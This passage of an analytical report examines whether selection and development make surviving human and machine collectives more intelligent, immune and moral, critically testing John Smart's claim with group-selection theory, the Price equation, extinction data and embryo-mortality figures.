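# Whether selection and development make surviving human and machine collectives increasingly intelligent, immune and moral

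## What the claim says and where it comes from

Writers on evolution and history have often held that a society, firm or civilization that survives long enough will become more intelligent and harder to destroy, and that its members will treat one another, and perhaps outsiders, with more care. Some credit selection, arguing that brutal and badly run societies collapse and that other people copy the ones that survive. Others think that societies develop much as organisms do, through stages in a regular order. The idea belongs partly to biology and partly to the philosophy of history. It is now relevant to technology too, because groups of interacting artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also last, fail and multiply.

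The futurist John Smart has stated the idea most explicitly. He started a small nonprofit, the Acceleration Studies Foundation, in 2003 to argue that technological change is speeding up, and in 2008 he and the philosopher Clément Vidal founded a research community named Evo Devo Universe. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) claims that "human and technological networks grow increasingly good, the longer we survive". He adds that this is true on average and that the goodness depends in some way on the networks' complexity.

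A dispute about sending messages to aliens prompted the essay. Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian astronomer who had recently died, had been sending greetings to nearby stars since 1999 from a radio telescope in Ukraine. He didn't ask anyone's permission, because he believed that any civilization able to receive the messages would be kinder and more advanced than ours. David Brin wanted an international debate before anyone sent anything. Smart agrees with Brin about the need for debate first, but more or less shares Zaitsev's view of what advanced civilizations would be like.

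His reason is that a "largely hidden but ever-growing network ethics and empathy" holds civilizations together. He grants that technology lets people do evil on a larger scale than before, but thinks they are less and less free to use it that way because they restrain themselves and one another. For evidence, he relies on writers who see a long decline in cruelty, chiefly Steven Pinker, Rutger Bregman and Norbert Elias. He thinks whatever succeeds biological life will probably also be more ethical than any living creature could be. Improve the News' *John Smart*, a collection of his statements, shows him already asserting in 2003 that AIs "will be, must be, far more ethical than us" because they can learn so much more.

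Smart concedes in his 2021 essay that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs", but he thinks they are still worth stating and arguing. He had been blunter about the wider theory behind them in *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), where he called the hypothesis of a developing universe a "just so" story, to be treated with caution until somebody can evaluate it objectively. These admissions are to his credit, but they fit poorly with the rest of the 2021 essay, in which he writes that well-built networks "always progress" and that postbiological life is "inevitable". Smart (2026) is mostly less cautious in a later essay on AI and resilience, where he reports that AI immune systems and AI ethics are already emerging, and that humans are domesticating their machines by retiring the ones that do not live well with them.

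Smart thinks people need to help bring goodness about. Smart (2015), in *Humanity Rising*, concludes that a better understanding of development would give humanity new moral duties to help predictable changes along and to widen free choice and the diversity of paths.

### Older versions of the idea

In the 2009 chapter, Smart lists more than forty predecessors, from Goethe to the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who suspected that the universe has a direction and that natural selection is only one of the processes driving it. The most important for the present claim is the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. He held that organisms and societies both develop from simple and uniform to complex and specialized, and he expected human character to adapt to peaceful social life. In 1875 his follower John Fiske applied evolutionary principles to life on other planets. According to *Cosmic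 Evolution*, a history of such thinking, astronomers and biologists of the time had little enthusiasm for such a broad philosophy, which had no empirical support.

Two writers who are missing from the list come closer to the moral half of the claim. Peter Kropotkin, a Russian naturalist and anarchist, argued in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that animals which help one another do best against a harsh environment, and he traced the same habit through villages and medieval guilds. Robert Wright argued in *Nonzero* (2000) that history keeps multiplying dealings from which both sides can gain, and so ties more and more people together. Neither argument gets as far as Smart needs. Kropotkin explains why members of a group would help each other, which leaves open how they treat everybody else, and Wright explains why a stranger might become worth trading with. (John Stewart, who is on Smart's list, has a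 fuller theory of how evolution widens cooperation.)

To these, Smart adds development, the second half of "evo devo". Biologists use "evo-devo" for the study of how the growth of embryos shapes and limits evolution. Smart drops the hyphen to distinguish his own speculative philosophy from that established science. In his usage, evolutionary processes are creative, divergent and unpredictable, while developmental processes converge on much the same outcome each time. If societies develop in this sense, their improvement would not depend on who happens to beat whom.

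### Five goals and three traits

Smart's theory includes a list of goals that complex systems supposedly pursue. Smart (2014) sets out five goals of social progress in *Plan 1*, the outline of his online *Foresight Guide*, then repeats them under the heading "natural" with two of the names changed.

| Goal | Gloss in the first list | Name and gloss in the second list | Trait in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
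| Innovation | Our abundant future | Innovation: the evolutionary drive | None |
| Intelligence | Our augmented future | Intelligence: the human-AI partnership | Intelligent |
| Interdependence | Our civil future | Morality: why empathy and ethics rule | Moral |
| Immunity | Our protected future | Security: strength from disruption | Immune |
| Sustainability | Our rebalanced future | Sustainability: the developmental drive | None |

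Intelligence and immunity carry over easily. The third row is harder because interdependence and morality are different things. A plantation owner and the people he enslaved depended on each other, but that did not make the arrangement moral. Evidence that the world is growing more interdependent, such as longer supply chains or more trade between former enemies, therefore does not show that it is growing more moral without an argument connecting the two. Smart has also used a shorter list of three mandates, in a conversation with the podcaster Steve Fisher. The notes to *Future of Systems with John Smart Part 2* give them as creation, protection and adaptation. Protection corresponds to immunity, but morality is not on the list, so it would have to come in as a means to one of the three.

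### The terms

Most of the words in the claim are too loosely defined in everyday use for the claim to be tested. The example of a street of restaurants can make their meanings more precise.

A *collective* is a set of interacting agents that can persist, fail or be copied as a unit. The agents may be cells, people, firms, states or AI systems. A restaurant is a collective because it can outlast its individual cooks and waiters, go bankrupt or open a second branch.

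*Selection* is change in a population that happens because some variants survive or get copied more than others and pass on their traits. For example, if restaurants with honest bills prosper and open branches that keep the same habits, honest billing spreads. If dishonest restaurants close but nobody copies the honest ones, average honesty rises only because the worst restaurants are gone. This is *survival sorting*, a weaker process in which traits are not passed on.

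*Development* is a predictable sequence of stages. Children lose their milk teeth and grow adult ones in much the same order whatever family they live in. No one has established such a sequence for restaurants, and whether societies have one is an open question. Smart believes they do, and compares their growing stability with that of an embryo. In The Trajectory's interview *John Smart*, he extends the sequence from chemistry through biology and nervous systems to digital minds.

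*Immunity* is a collective's capacity to resist outside attack, cheating by its own members, and shocks. The restaurant has a lock on the door, a till that records every sale, and savings for a bad winter. Judging its immunity requires examining these protections, because inferring immunity from the restaurant's survival would make "survivors are immune" true by definition.

It is easy to make the same mistake with intelligence. Evo Devo Universe, the website of Smart's research community, equates it with "general adaptiveness", meaning a growing capacity to learn about the environment, reshape it, and persist in a wider range of conditions. The first two abilities could be measured, but the third is survival again, so any fair test has to leave it out.

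*Moral* has two senses here. *Parochial cooperation* is help for one's own group combined with indifference or hostility to outsiders, as when the waiters share their tips fairly and cover for a sick colleague but agree among themselves to overcharge tourists. *Inclusive morality* is concern that extends to outsiders, the powerless and others who cannot repay it, as when the owner feeds a penniless traveller, knowing that she will never come back. Smart's "ethics and empathy" covers both, but his uses of the claim require the inclusive sense. Zaitsev's aliens might be considerate to each other and still use a message from Earth to find food. A collective of machines could likewise be loyal to its own members and care nothing for people.

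Smart's own term is "network", where the definitions above use "collective". When a commenter named Alex asked what a network was, Smart replied that the question might be hard to answer well today. He offered life itself as an example, meaning all living things joined by constant exchange and feedback. Individuals and species die, he says, but life as a network is immortal. The choice of word matters a lot, because a restaurant or an empire can visibly fail and a network of that size hardly can.

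### Four readings

The 2021 essay conflates at least four claims. Smart asks about "surviving" intelligence, says "on average", refers to the "leading edge" of complexity, and ends with "the longer we survive". Each phrase implies a different claim, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The **survivor reading** is that collectives that lasted are better than the ones that failed. Testing it would require scoring a set of collectives on intelligence, immunity or morality at one date and then seeing which failed. Scoring them afterwards would be unreliable, since the winners usually write the description of the losers. Evidence against the reading would be that the two groups scored alike, or that the gentler and cleverer collectives failed more often, for instance because brutal neighbours conquered them.

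On the **average reading**, the typical collective alive today is better than the typical collective of an earlier time. This does not follow from the survivor reading. Suppose a street has ten restaurants, five that deserve 4 out of 10 for honesty and five that deserve 8, for an average of 6. If three of the worse ones close, the average rises to about 6.9, although no restaurant has become more honest. If three newcomers then open, each deserving a 4, the average returns to 6. The survivors are more honest on average than the restaurants that closed, but the street as a whole is no more honest than before. A flat or falling average, with newcomers counted, would refute the average reading. Testing it also requires choosing whether to average over collectives or over the people in them, because a single vast and cruel empire hardly changes the first average but can dominate the second.

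On the **leading-edge reading**, only the most complex collectives improve, and the rest may stay as they are. Evo Devo Universe applies this reading to intelligence, which it describes as growing in "a subset of the network". The reading is modest and may well be the most defensible of the four, but it requires a measure of complexity that does not include goodness. Otherwise one could call the admirable societies of each age the leading edge and find progress every time. Given such a measure, the reading fails if the most complex societies of later periods treat people no better than those of earlier periods did, or if they improve only in intelligence and immunity.

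On the **ageing reading**, each collective gets better as it grows older. This is the strongest reading and the closest to the idea of development. Testing it requires following the same collectives over time, because comparing old collectives with young ones can't separate real improvement from the early death of the weak. The commenter made a similar complaint about the comparison with embryos, calling it survivorship bias. Collectives that become stupider, frailer or crueller with age would count against this reading. Smart himself gives an example, the Roman Empire, which he says grew "overdeveloped, brittle, senescent" and had to fail.

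Smart does not take Rome as a counterexample, because he applies the claim to the wider network rather than to the empire. He replies to the commenter that the empire fell but the network survived: learning moved to the Middle East, monks spread practical techniques, and water wheels multiplied across Europe. The commenter was unpersuaded. Travel in the former empire became less reliable, trade became more difficult, and life in England got worse for many people after the Romans left, which looks to him like a network breaking up. He reckoned that western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover. Both descriptions could be accurate. Smart says the network is "almost always progressing somewhere", and since some place nearly always will be, decline elsewhere is hard to count against the claim. To make this version testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which network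 they mean and how long a setback it could suffer before they gave up the claim.

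## What selection among collectives can and cannot do

Smart credits selection and development together, but biologists understand selection far better. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble everyone else (heredity). Some variants must leave more offspring than others because of how they differ (differences in fitness). Biologists usually apply the idea to plants and animals, but any population that meets these conditions can change by natural selection, even if its members are not organisms.

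### States, firms and religions

States, firms and religions vary widely, and some do much better than others, so they easily meet two of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The third, heredity, is harder to meet, because it is not obvious what would count as a state's offspring.

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober points out that when people pass on a trait by teaching, we can count either their babies or their students as offspring. Religions gain members both ways. The Hutterites, a communal Christian sect in North America, have grown quickly because they have large families and few of their children leave. The Shakers were celibate, so they could have only students. One count can also rise while the other falls, since a sect that sends its young adults abroad as missionaries may win converts but have fewer children.

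Firms come closer to having offspring in the ordinary sense. Richerson et al. give examples in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016), a review of the evidence that competition between groups has shaped human societies. In the laser industry, people who left a company to start their own took its capabilities with them. Much of a firm's know-how consists of unwritten habits, so rivals struggle to copy it even after hiring some of its staff, though they sometimes succeed. German dye makers in the nineteenth century recruited university chemists and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 they had overtaken the British firms that started the industry, and Britain and America later copied the laboratories.

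States fit the model worst. A few have something like offspring, as when a province secedes and keeps the old legal code. Far more often a state grows, or its neighbours borrow some of its institutions. Japan in the late nineteenth century modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then on Prussia's, so it drew on several states without being a copy of any of them. The world also has only about two hundred states, and in so small a population luck can easily outweigh the advantage of good institutions.

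Carlos Santana and colleagues (2016) point out that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, as when converts to a new religion keep parts of the old one. Selection among groups may not explain which traits they adopt. This is a problem for Smart's view, because a defeated kingdom may copy the victor's artillery but not its courts, which would spread military power without spreading justice.

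Some customs pass down faithfully. Richerson et al. cite a comparison of 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies. Family and kinship customs mostly followed a people's ancestry, judged by language, while the division of labour between men and women spread readily between neighbours. So heredity among collectives exists but is patchy. It is probably more accurate to think of customs as what multiplies, and of states, firms and religions as their carriers.

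### Survival sorting

A population can appear to improve without heredity. For example, 1,000 collectives might consist of 500 frail ones, each with a 50% risk of failure in each period, and 500 sturdy ones, each with a 10% risk. No new collectives form, and the existing ones never change.

| Periods elapsed | Frail collectives left | Sturdy collectives left | Average risk in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
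| 0 | 500 | 500 | 30% |
| 1 | 250 | 450 | 24% |
| 2 | 125 | 405 | 19% |
| 3 | about 63 | about 364 | 16% |

The average risk has nearly halved, only because the frail collectives disappeared faster. Nearly three quarters of the sturdy collectives remain, compared with an eighth of the frail ones. This supports the survivor reading of Smart's claim, that collectives which lasted are better than those that failed, at least if "better" means sturdier.

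It doesn't support the ageing reading, because every survivor faces the same risk it started with. The best collectives at the end are also no safer than the best at the beginning, with a 10% risk in both cases.

Whether the average collective becomes less likely to fail depends on the newcomers, as it did with the restaurants. If new collectives replace every one that fails, and half of them are frail and half sturdy, the average risk of failure falls for a while and then levels off at about 17%, because as many frail collectives enter in each period as fail. If all the newcomers are frail, the average risk rises towards 50%.

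Sorting also acts only on whatever causes collectives to fail. If collectives survive because they live on islands, sorting will leave mostly islanders, who may be no cleverer or kinder than anyone else.

To get beyond this, successful collectives have to multiply and pass on their traits, and somebody has to keep producing new variants. Skeptic's *Evolution Thrives On Cooperation* emphasizes multiplication so strongly that it treats the removal of the unfit as almost irrelevant to progress. This is partly right, because in a growing population one variant can take over without anything dying. But the article defines "better" cooperation as cooperation that makes the partners more prolific, so its conclusion that evolution finds ever better cooperation is close to true by definition. One of its examples is the chicken, which has become extremely numerous by "cooperating" with farmers, but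 the poor lives of battery hens suggest that numbers are a bad measure of progress.

### Selection between groups and within them

So far this report has treated each collective as a single thing that lasts or fails, but its members can gain at its expense. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, describes an example from a group of shrimp-like animals. Males that invest heavily in sexual competition beat other males of their species, but species whose males competed hardest were ten times as likely to go extinct.

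George Price, an American who taught himself population genetics, worked out in the early 1970s how to add up the two effects. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a whole population and *pₖ* their share in group *k*. Let *Wₖ* be the average fitness in group *k*, meaning the number of successors each member leaves on average, and *W* the average fitness in the whole population. Writing Δ for the change over one generation, the Price equation is

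*W* Δ*p* = Cov(*Wₖ*, *pₖ*) + E(*Wₖ* Δ*pₖ*)

The first term on the right is between-group selection. It is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The last term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups that grow more. When nothing else alters the mix inside a group, this is within-group selection, and it is negative if cooperators do worse than their neighbours. (Both terms also weight groups by their initial size, which is equal in the example below.)

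Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Each person's fitness is 1 plus the share of cooperators in their group, minus 0.1 if they cooperate.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.7 | 1.1 | |
| Fitness of anyone else | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Cooperators one generation later | 136 of 172 (79.1%) | 22 of 118 (18.6%) | 158 of 290 (54.5%) |

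The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises overall, because group A, where most people are cooperators, has grown much faster than group B. In the equation, between-group selection adds about 5.6 percentage points to the cooperators' share and within-group selection subtracts about 1.1, for a net gain of about 4.5.

The overall share of cooperators rises only if the groups differ enough. If the groups had started with 60 and 40 cooperators instead of 80 and 20, group A would still have grown faster, but the overall share would have fallen from 50% to 49%. With 50 cooperators in each group, the between-group term would have been zero and the share would have fallen to about 48.3%.

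Biologists measure such differences with F_ST, the fraction of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than among the members of each group. It is 0 if all groups have the same mix and 1 if each group is uniform and the groups differ. A trait that lowers its bearers' fitness spreads only if the benefit to the group is more than (1 − F_ST)/F_ST times the loss to the individual. In the example, a group of only cooperators would have an average fitness 0.9 higher than a group with none, and a cooperator's fitness is 0.1 lower than his neighbours', so the ratio is 9 to 1. Cooperation therefore spreads only if F_ST is above 10%. F_ST is 36% when the groups start with 80% and 20% cooperators, and only 4% when they start with 60% and 40%.

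Differences between groups can disappear in two ways. If everyone mixes after the first generation and forms new groups with the same proportion of cooperators, cooperators drop from 54.5% to 52.8% in the next generation and keep falling. If the groups stay strictly apart, cooperators reach a peak of about 69% after seven generations. By then nearly everybody belongs to group A, where the share of cooperators has been falling all along, so their overall share starts to fall too. Between-group selection can sustain cooperation only if something keeps making groups different, for example if groups split unevenly or if their members punish people who break local rules.

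### Group extinction in New Guinea

Selection among groups matters only if real groups fail often enough. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), the anthropologists Joseph Soltis and Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson used ethnographers' records from New Guinea, where clans fought one another frequently, to calculate how many groups disappeared in each generation. Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, reports their figures as 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared every 25 years. At the median rate, a clan has an even chance of lasting about 95 years.

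Soltis and colleagues inferred that a custom which helps its group would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. A rough calculation helps explain why it takes so long. Suppose 16.7% of clans without the custom fail in each generation, no clan with it fails, and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The custom takes about 24 generations, or 600 years, to spread from a tenth of the clans to nine tenths. If it only halves the risk of failure, it takes nearly twice as long.

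This is quick compared with most genetic evolution, but much too slow to explain some of the changes Smart points to. European states gave up judicial torture over roughly a century, and not because the states that used it had died out.

When a clan went extinct here, it had typically lost a war and its members had scattered to live with relatives in other clans. Evolving Thoughts' *Sociobiology 4* (2007), a blog post on the philosophy of group selection, describes a problem with heredity in cases like this. An animal's genes pass through a single fertilized egg, which lets selection filter them, but a tribe has no such bottleneck. When it absorbs another tribe, the newcomers keep their memories and values, and the result is a blend. The post notes that a moral tribe could prevent this only by annihilating its immoral neighbours, which would itself be immoral.

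Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) agree that refugees ruin the case for selection on genes, because they carry the losers' genes into the winning groups. They think selection can still act on customs, because people tend to copy the majority and hosts punish newcomers who ignore the local rules, so refugees may give up their old customs. This argument is convincing when refugees arrive a few at a time, but weaker when a small people conquers a large one. The Manchus, for example, took China in the seventeenth century and governed it largely through Chinese institutions.

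The same authors acknowledge a more serious gap, which is that the New Guinea records contain little about which customs distinguished the winning clans from the losing ones. The study therefore shows that groups fail often enough for selection to act, but not that selection favoured cooperation or any other particular trait. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich think the Nuer and Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, are more informative. The Nuer's rules about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, held larger tribes together. This let the Nuer put more men into a fight, and they expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense. Here one can at least name the custom that spread and its advantage, which was military.

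Turchin objects instead that the failures happened at the wrong scale. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, so whole peoples must rarely have wiped one another out. The clans that did disappear mostly lost to clans of the same people, with much the same customs. In the Price equation, a high failure rate has little effect if winners and losers are alike. Turchin concludes that mountains and forest kept New Guinea's constant warfare from building larger societies. He contrasts New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where one people after another swept across thousands of kilometres and replaced the local languages.

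### The dispute over cultural group selection

Richerson et al. use "cultural group selection" to mean selection among groups that differ in learned customs. They describe three ways it can happen. Groups can fail or multiply, as the New Guinea clans did. Members of less successful groups can imitate more successful ones, as British firms imitated German laboratories. People can also move between groups, as when migrants leave corrupt and lawless countries for better-governed ones.

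Imitation and migration can work much faster than extinction, which makes the theory more plausible as an explanation of recent history. They also make it less like Smart's claim, which is about survival. If a country reforms its courts because it envies its neighbour's, bad courts become rarer although no country has failed. The result depends on what people admire and manage to copy, which can include conquest as well as justice.

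The theory does not require people to sacrifice themselves, either. Two villages might divide irrigation water among their members by different rules. Once most people in a village follow its rule and fine those who break it, obedience is in everyone's interest, so cheats do not gradually take over from within. The villages can then stay different for a long time, and the one with the better rule may grow faster or attract imitators. Selection within the village does not work against the better rule, whereas it worked against the cooperators in the Price example. But fines can sustain almost any rule, including a cruel or pointless one, so a village may be stuck with a bad rule until competition with a better-run neighbour displaces it.

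This requires people to adopt local customs faster than migrants bring in foreign ones, and modellers disagree about how often they do. Laurent Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and colleagues reached more sceptical conclusions with models in which local learning was too weak to keep groups distinct, or in which everybody mixed every generation. The disagreement is partly about facts, so measuring how much groups differ should help resolve it.

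Using large opinion surveys, Richerson et al. found cultural F_ST values above 1% among political, ethnic and religious groups and nations, and above 60% for some traits. In an earlier comparison of neighbouring peoples, cultural differences were about ten times as large as genetic ones. This is good evidence that selection among groups has more variation to act on in culture than in genes. But the range of values matters, because at an F_ST of 1%, a custom that harms the individual has to benefit its group by 99 times as much to spread, while at 50% the benefit only has to exceed the harm. The surveys also covered attitudes to matters such as immigration and state control of the economy, and no one knows how much most of these attitudes harm the people who hold them or benefit their groups.

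Steven Pinker, whose history of declining violence Smart relies on, rejects the whole approach. In *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) he objects that a successful group is usually one that has become large, rich or powerful, rather than one that has left many copies of itself. He adds that people often create new customs to solve a problem, whereas genetic mutations are blind. So he thinks talk of selection adds little to historians' observation that some societies have traits that help them grow and conquer. He also doubts that people have evolved to sacrifice themselves for their group, and argues that when they do, it is often because somebody has forced, paid or manipulated them.

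Richerson, Boyd and Henrich had already answered part of this in 2003. They argued that selection does not require exact copying or blind variation, and that an evolutionary model can easily include deliberate choice as long as people cannot foresee everything. If they could, they would all adopt the best institutions at once and nothing would need to evolve. This seems right, since the Price equation applies however the variants arose. On coercion, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Richerson et al. say that rewards and punishments can reduce or remove the need for altruism, and that only a minority of people behave altruistically in experiments. A society that wins because it conscripts its peasants efficiently would still be a case of cultural group selection, and they themselves write "CGS is not utopian!" about religions that unite believers by teaching them to hate outsiders.

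Pinker's complaint that the theory adds little is harder to dismiss. To add something, the theory has to explain cases that rival accounts explain less well. Many evolutionists think that helping relatives and returning favours are enough to explain human cooperation, or that people treat strangers well because their instincts evolved in small bands where almost everyone was likely to meet again. In *The sketch is blank*, a commentary on the 2016 review, Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton denied that the review contained any evidence for the theory's explanatory role. That is too harsh, given the German dye makers and the Nuer. But Richerson et al. admit that hardly anyone has accurately measured the strength of any of their three processes.

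In a later test that covered far more ground than New Guinea, Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) mapped the largest societies in Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. Such societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where war was more intense, while the land's natural potential for farming made no difference. The researchers used distance from the Eurasian steppe as a stand-in for the intensity of war, which leaves some doubt about the cause, because living near the steppe also brought trade and new technology. They also measured societies only by size, which doesn't show whether an empire is large because its subjects cooperate willingly or because it enslaves them.

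## Whether development adds a direction that selection lacks

Selection has no fixed direction. It favours whatever helps collectives last or multiply in current conditions, and when conditions change it can reverse earlier changes, as when fish that settle in dark caves lose their eyes over many generations. If collectives reliably become more intelligent, immune and moral, something else probably has to supply the direction, and Smart proposes that development does.

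*Evolutionary Development* (Smart, 2019) uses a frog to illustrate the difference between unpredictable evolution and predictable development. Chance determines which genes go into each egg and how each frog's cells are arranged, so these processes create new information and count as evolutionary. The traits that all frogs of a species share count as developmental because they conserve old information. In the comments under his 2021 essay, Smart estimates that about 95% of change in a complex system is unpredictable and 5% predictable, but thinks the 5% matters just as much in the long run because it constrains the rest. He then asks whether anyone knows a statistical test for such constraints, which suggests that he didn't have one.

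Smart's definition of development is too broad. In the 2019 chapter he counts the motion of the planets and the second law of thermodynamics as developmental because they are predictable. By that standard, a stone rolling downhill is developing. A tadpole's growth is different because it follows inherited instructions that affected whether earlier frogs survived. If any reliable trend counts as development, it is easy to show that societies develop, but that is little evidence that they improve. Organisms also develop towards old age and death, and one of Smart's examples of development is economic inequality, which he says predictably rises as money, goods and information flow faster.

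Biologists have evidence that development steers evolution in a more modest way. Adult centipedes always have an odd number of pairs of legs, so selection has no even-numbered adults to act on. Evo Devo Universe cites *Evolution Evolving* (2024), in which Kevin Lala and colleagues argue that such biases shape what selection can do. The website acknowledges that these biologists might not endorse its extension of the idea to planets and the universe. The bias in centipedes also doesn't direct evolution towards better centipedes. Development doesn't always have a single outcome, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolution and Development* describes how the same genes can produce different normal bodies in different environments. A female honeybee larva, for example, becomes a queen or a worker depending on how the hive feeds her.

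People have long compared history to the growth of a body. Evolving Thoughts' *Development of the universe* (2008) compares Smart's project to Auguste Comte's fixed stages of society and Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's belief that species have a youth, a maturity and an old age. But the post also allows that observation might show which historical processes are predictable, as it has for the life cycles of stars.

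### The embryo comparison

Smart's main evidence that development brings stability is human pregnancy. Evo Devo Universe puts the spontaneous abortion rate at 40% in week 1 and 0.1% in week 42, and attributes the fall to increasingly complex networks that stabilize the fetus. It suggests that similar processes may operate in organizations, cultures and the cosmos.

Alex, the commenter who asked Smart what a network was, had a simpler explanation, that genetic defects kill many embryos early and the survivors were sound from the start. Smart replied that he was describing a survival curve, in which the chance of further survival keeps rising until maturity. He accepted that some defective embryos die early, but his "intuition" was that maturing regulatory systems matter more. Alex answered with the story of wartime analysts who had to recommend armour where returning bombers had no holes,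 because bombers hit there had not come back.

Smart thought the two of them were talking past each other, and to some extent they were. A survival curve shows that the risk falls but not why. The average risk can fall even if no individual's risk does, as with the frail and sturdy collectives in the previous section.

Smart also made a partial concession about complexity after Alex pointed out that the brain loses connections as it matures. Smart said he had meant the stability of the brain's regulation, which increases as connections are pruned. This is plausible, but hard to reconcile with the website's explanation that growing complexity stabilizes the fetus, and with Smart's belief that goodness grows with complexity.

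To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to grade embryos at the start and track the risk of death in each grade. Among sound embryos, the risk should stay flat if early deaths of defective ones explain the whole decline, and fall if maturing also matters. Fertility clinics come close to this experiment when they test an embryo's chromosomes before placing it in the womb. Embryos that pass still fail more often around implantation, when they attach to the womb, than later, so defective chromosomes don't explain the whole decline in risk. But the test misses smaller defects, and implantation may be dangerous whatever the state of the embryo's networks.

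Another approach is to compare how embryos of different ages cope with the same shock. Thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, deformed babies' limbs if their mothers took it during a few weeks of early pregnancy, so an older fetus was safer in this respect. But a very young embryo can split in two and grow into healthy twins, whereas splitting would kill a fetus. Bodies seem to become tougher in some ways and more fragile in others as they develop.

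The percentages are also questionable. Doctors count the weeks of pregnancy from the last menstrual period, about two weeks before fertilization, so in week 1 there is no embryo to lose. The 40% presumably refers to the week after fertilization, but week 42 only makes sense on the doctors' count. Jarvis, Trounson and Senn (2016), in *Estimating limits for natural human embryo mortality*, note that there are no direct data on losses between fertilization and implantation, roughly that first week. In *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction*, Jarvis lists published estimates of 30% to 75% for losses before and during implantation, and 46% to 90% for the whole of pregnancy. He considers some of them implausible, since a 90% loss would mean that at most one menstrual cycle in ten could lead to a birth.

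*If God Hates Abortion Why Do So Many Occur Spontaneously in Humans?*, from the Christian organization Reasons to Believe, quotes Jarvis's own view that 60% to 90% of embryos probably survive the first week in healthy women. That implies a loss of 10% to 40%, so Smart's 40% is possible but at the top of the range. An evolutionary biologist writing for Medical Xpress (2022) gives a higher figure, with around 60% of embryos lost before anyone may know of the pregnancy. The biologist attributes most embryo deaths to random genetic errors, which favours Alex's explanation.

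Smart's figure for week 42 is about the right size, but the risk of stillbirth is rising at that point in pregnancy. *Risks of stillbirth and neonatal death with advancing gestation at term*, a review covering 15 million pregnancies, found that the risk increased from 0.11 per 1,000 pregnancies at 37 weeks to 3.18 per 1,000, or about 0.3%, at 42 weeks. A Korean study, *Optimal time of delivery to reduce the risk of infant mortality*, found a stillbirth risk of about 0.09% at 42 weeks, which is close to Smart's figure but was the highest in the study. In *Stillbirth risk by fetal size among 126.5 million births in 15 countries*, which counts stillbirths as a share of births in each week, the rate was lowest at 39 weeks and then rose.

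Smart could reply that he expects this, because he thinks overdevelopment eventually makes organisms brittle. But if stability first rises and then falls, we can't tell from the comparison whether a civilization is becoming safer unless we know how far through its life it is.

### Convergence and contingency

A better reason to expect direction is that evolution often reaches the same result by different routes. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Simon Conway Morris describes hundreds of examples. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes, and sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same shape. He concludes that something like human beings was close to inevitable once life began on a planet like ours. George McGhee argues in *Convergent Evolution* (2011) that only a limited number of forms work, so different lineages repeatedly evolve them. Cultures converge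 too. People in several parts of the world independently invented farming and, later, writing.

Smart takes this further than most. He thinks the best body for using tools in groups is that of a bilaterally symmetrical land animal with four limbs, two of them ending in hands, and he expects intelligent aliens to look roughly human. Alex thought any creature with a good brain and something to grip with would do. He accepted that physics makes swimming animals alike, but doubted that anything similar constrains social life. Smart replied that evolution would give all such beings a few moral instincts, like returning favours, and that most would share many others.

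Similarly, the philosopher and biologist Kelly Smith (2015) suggests in *Researcher explores how the universe creates reason, morality* that evolution may favour sociality, reason and culture as a "package deal", so that intelligent aliens would probably agree with us that rational, social creatures are morally special. This would benefit humans who met them, but not necessarily other animals, such as chickens.

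The convergence is real, but selection can explain most of it. Water slows down animals that aren't streamlined, so selection can make fast swimmers streamlined without a developmental programme for the whole of life. This weakens Smart's theory of two processes more than it weakens his belief that history has a direction, because selection within tight physical limits could give it one by itself.

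The harder problem is that bad traits also converge. Several ant lineages have independently evolved to raid other colonies for young, which grow up to work for their captors. Human societies that had no contact with one another have kept slaves. Counting only the good convergences would make evolution's results look more benign than they are. Convergence also sometimes fails to occur. Australia was isolated for tens of millions of years and produced marsupial versions of the mole and the wolf, but no animal there cooked with fire until humans arrived.

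Stephen Jay Gould, the best-known opponent of inevitability, argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if we could replay the history of life from an early point, we would almost certainly get a different result. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 508 million years old that contains many strange animals. Gould thought no observer at the time could have guessed which of them would leave descendants. Palaeontologists have since placed many of these animals in familiar groups, which weakens the example. But mammals might still be small and inconspicuous if an asteroid had not wiped out all dinosaurs except birds, and the impact had nothing to do with the merits of either group.

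Richard Lenski found a way to replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical flasks. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows for between six and seven generations. They also regularly freeze samples so they can restart a population from an earlier point.

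Much of what happened was predictable. All twelve populations evolved larger cells and came to grow faster than their ancestor. But the liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it, and none of the other eleven has done so in the tens of thousands of generations since.

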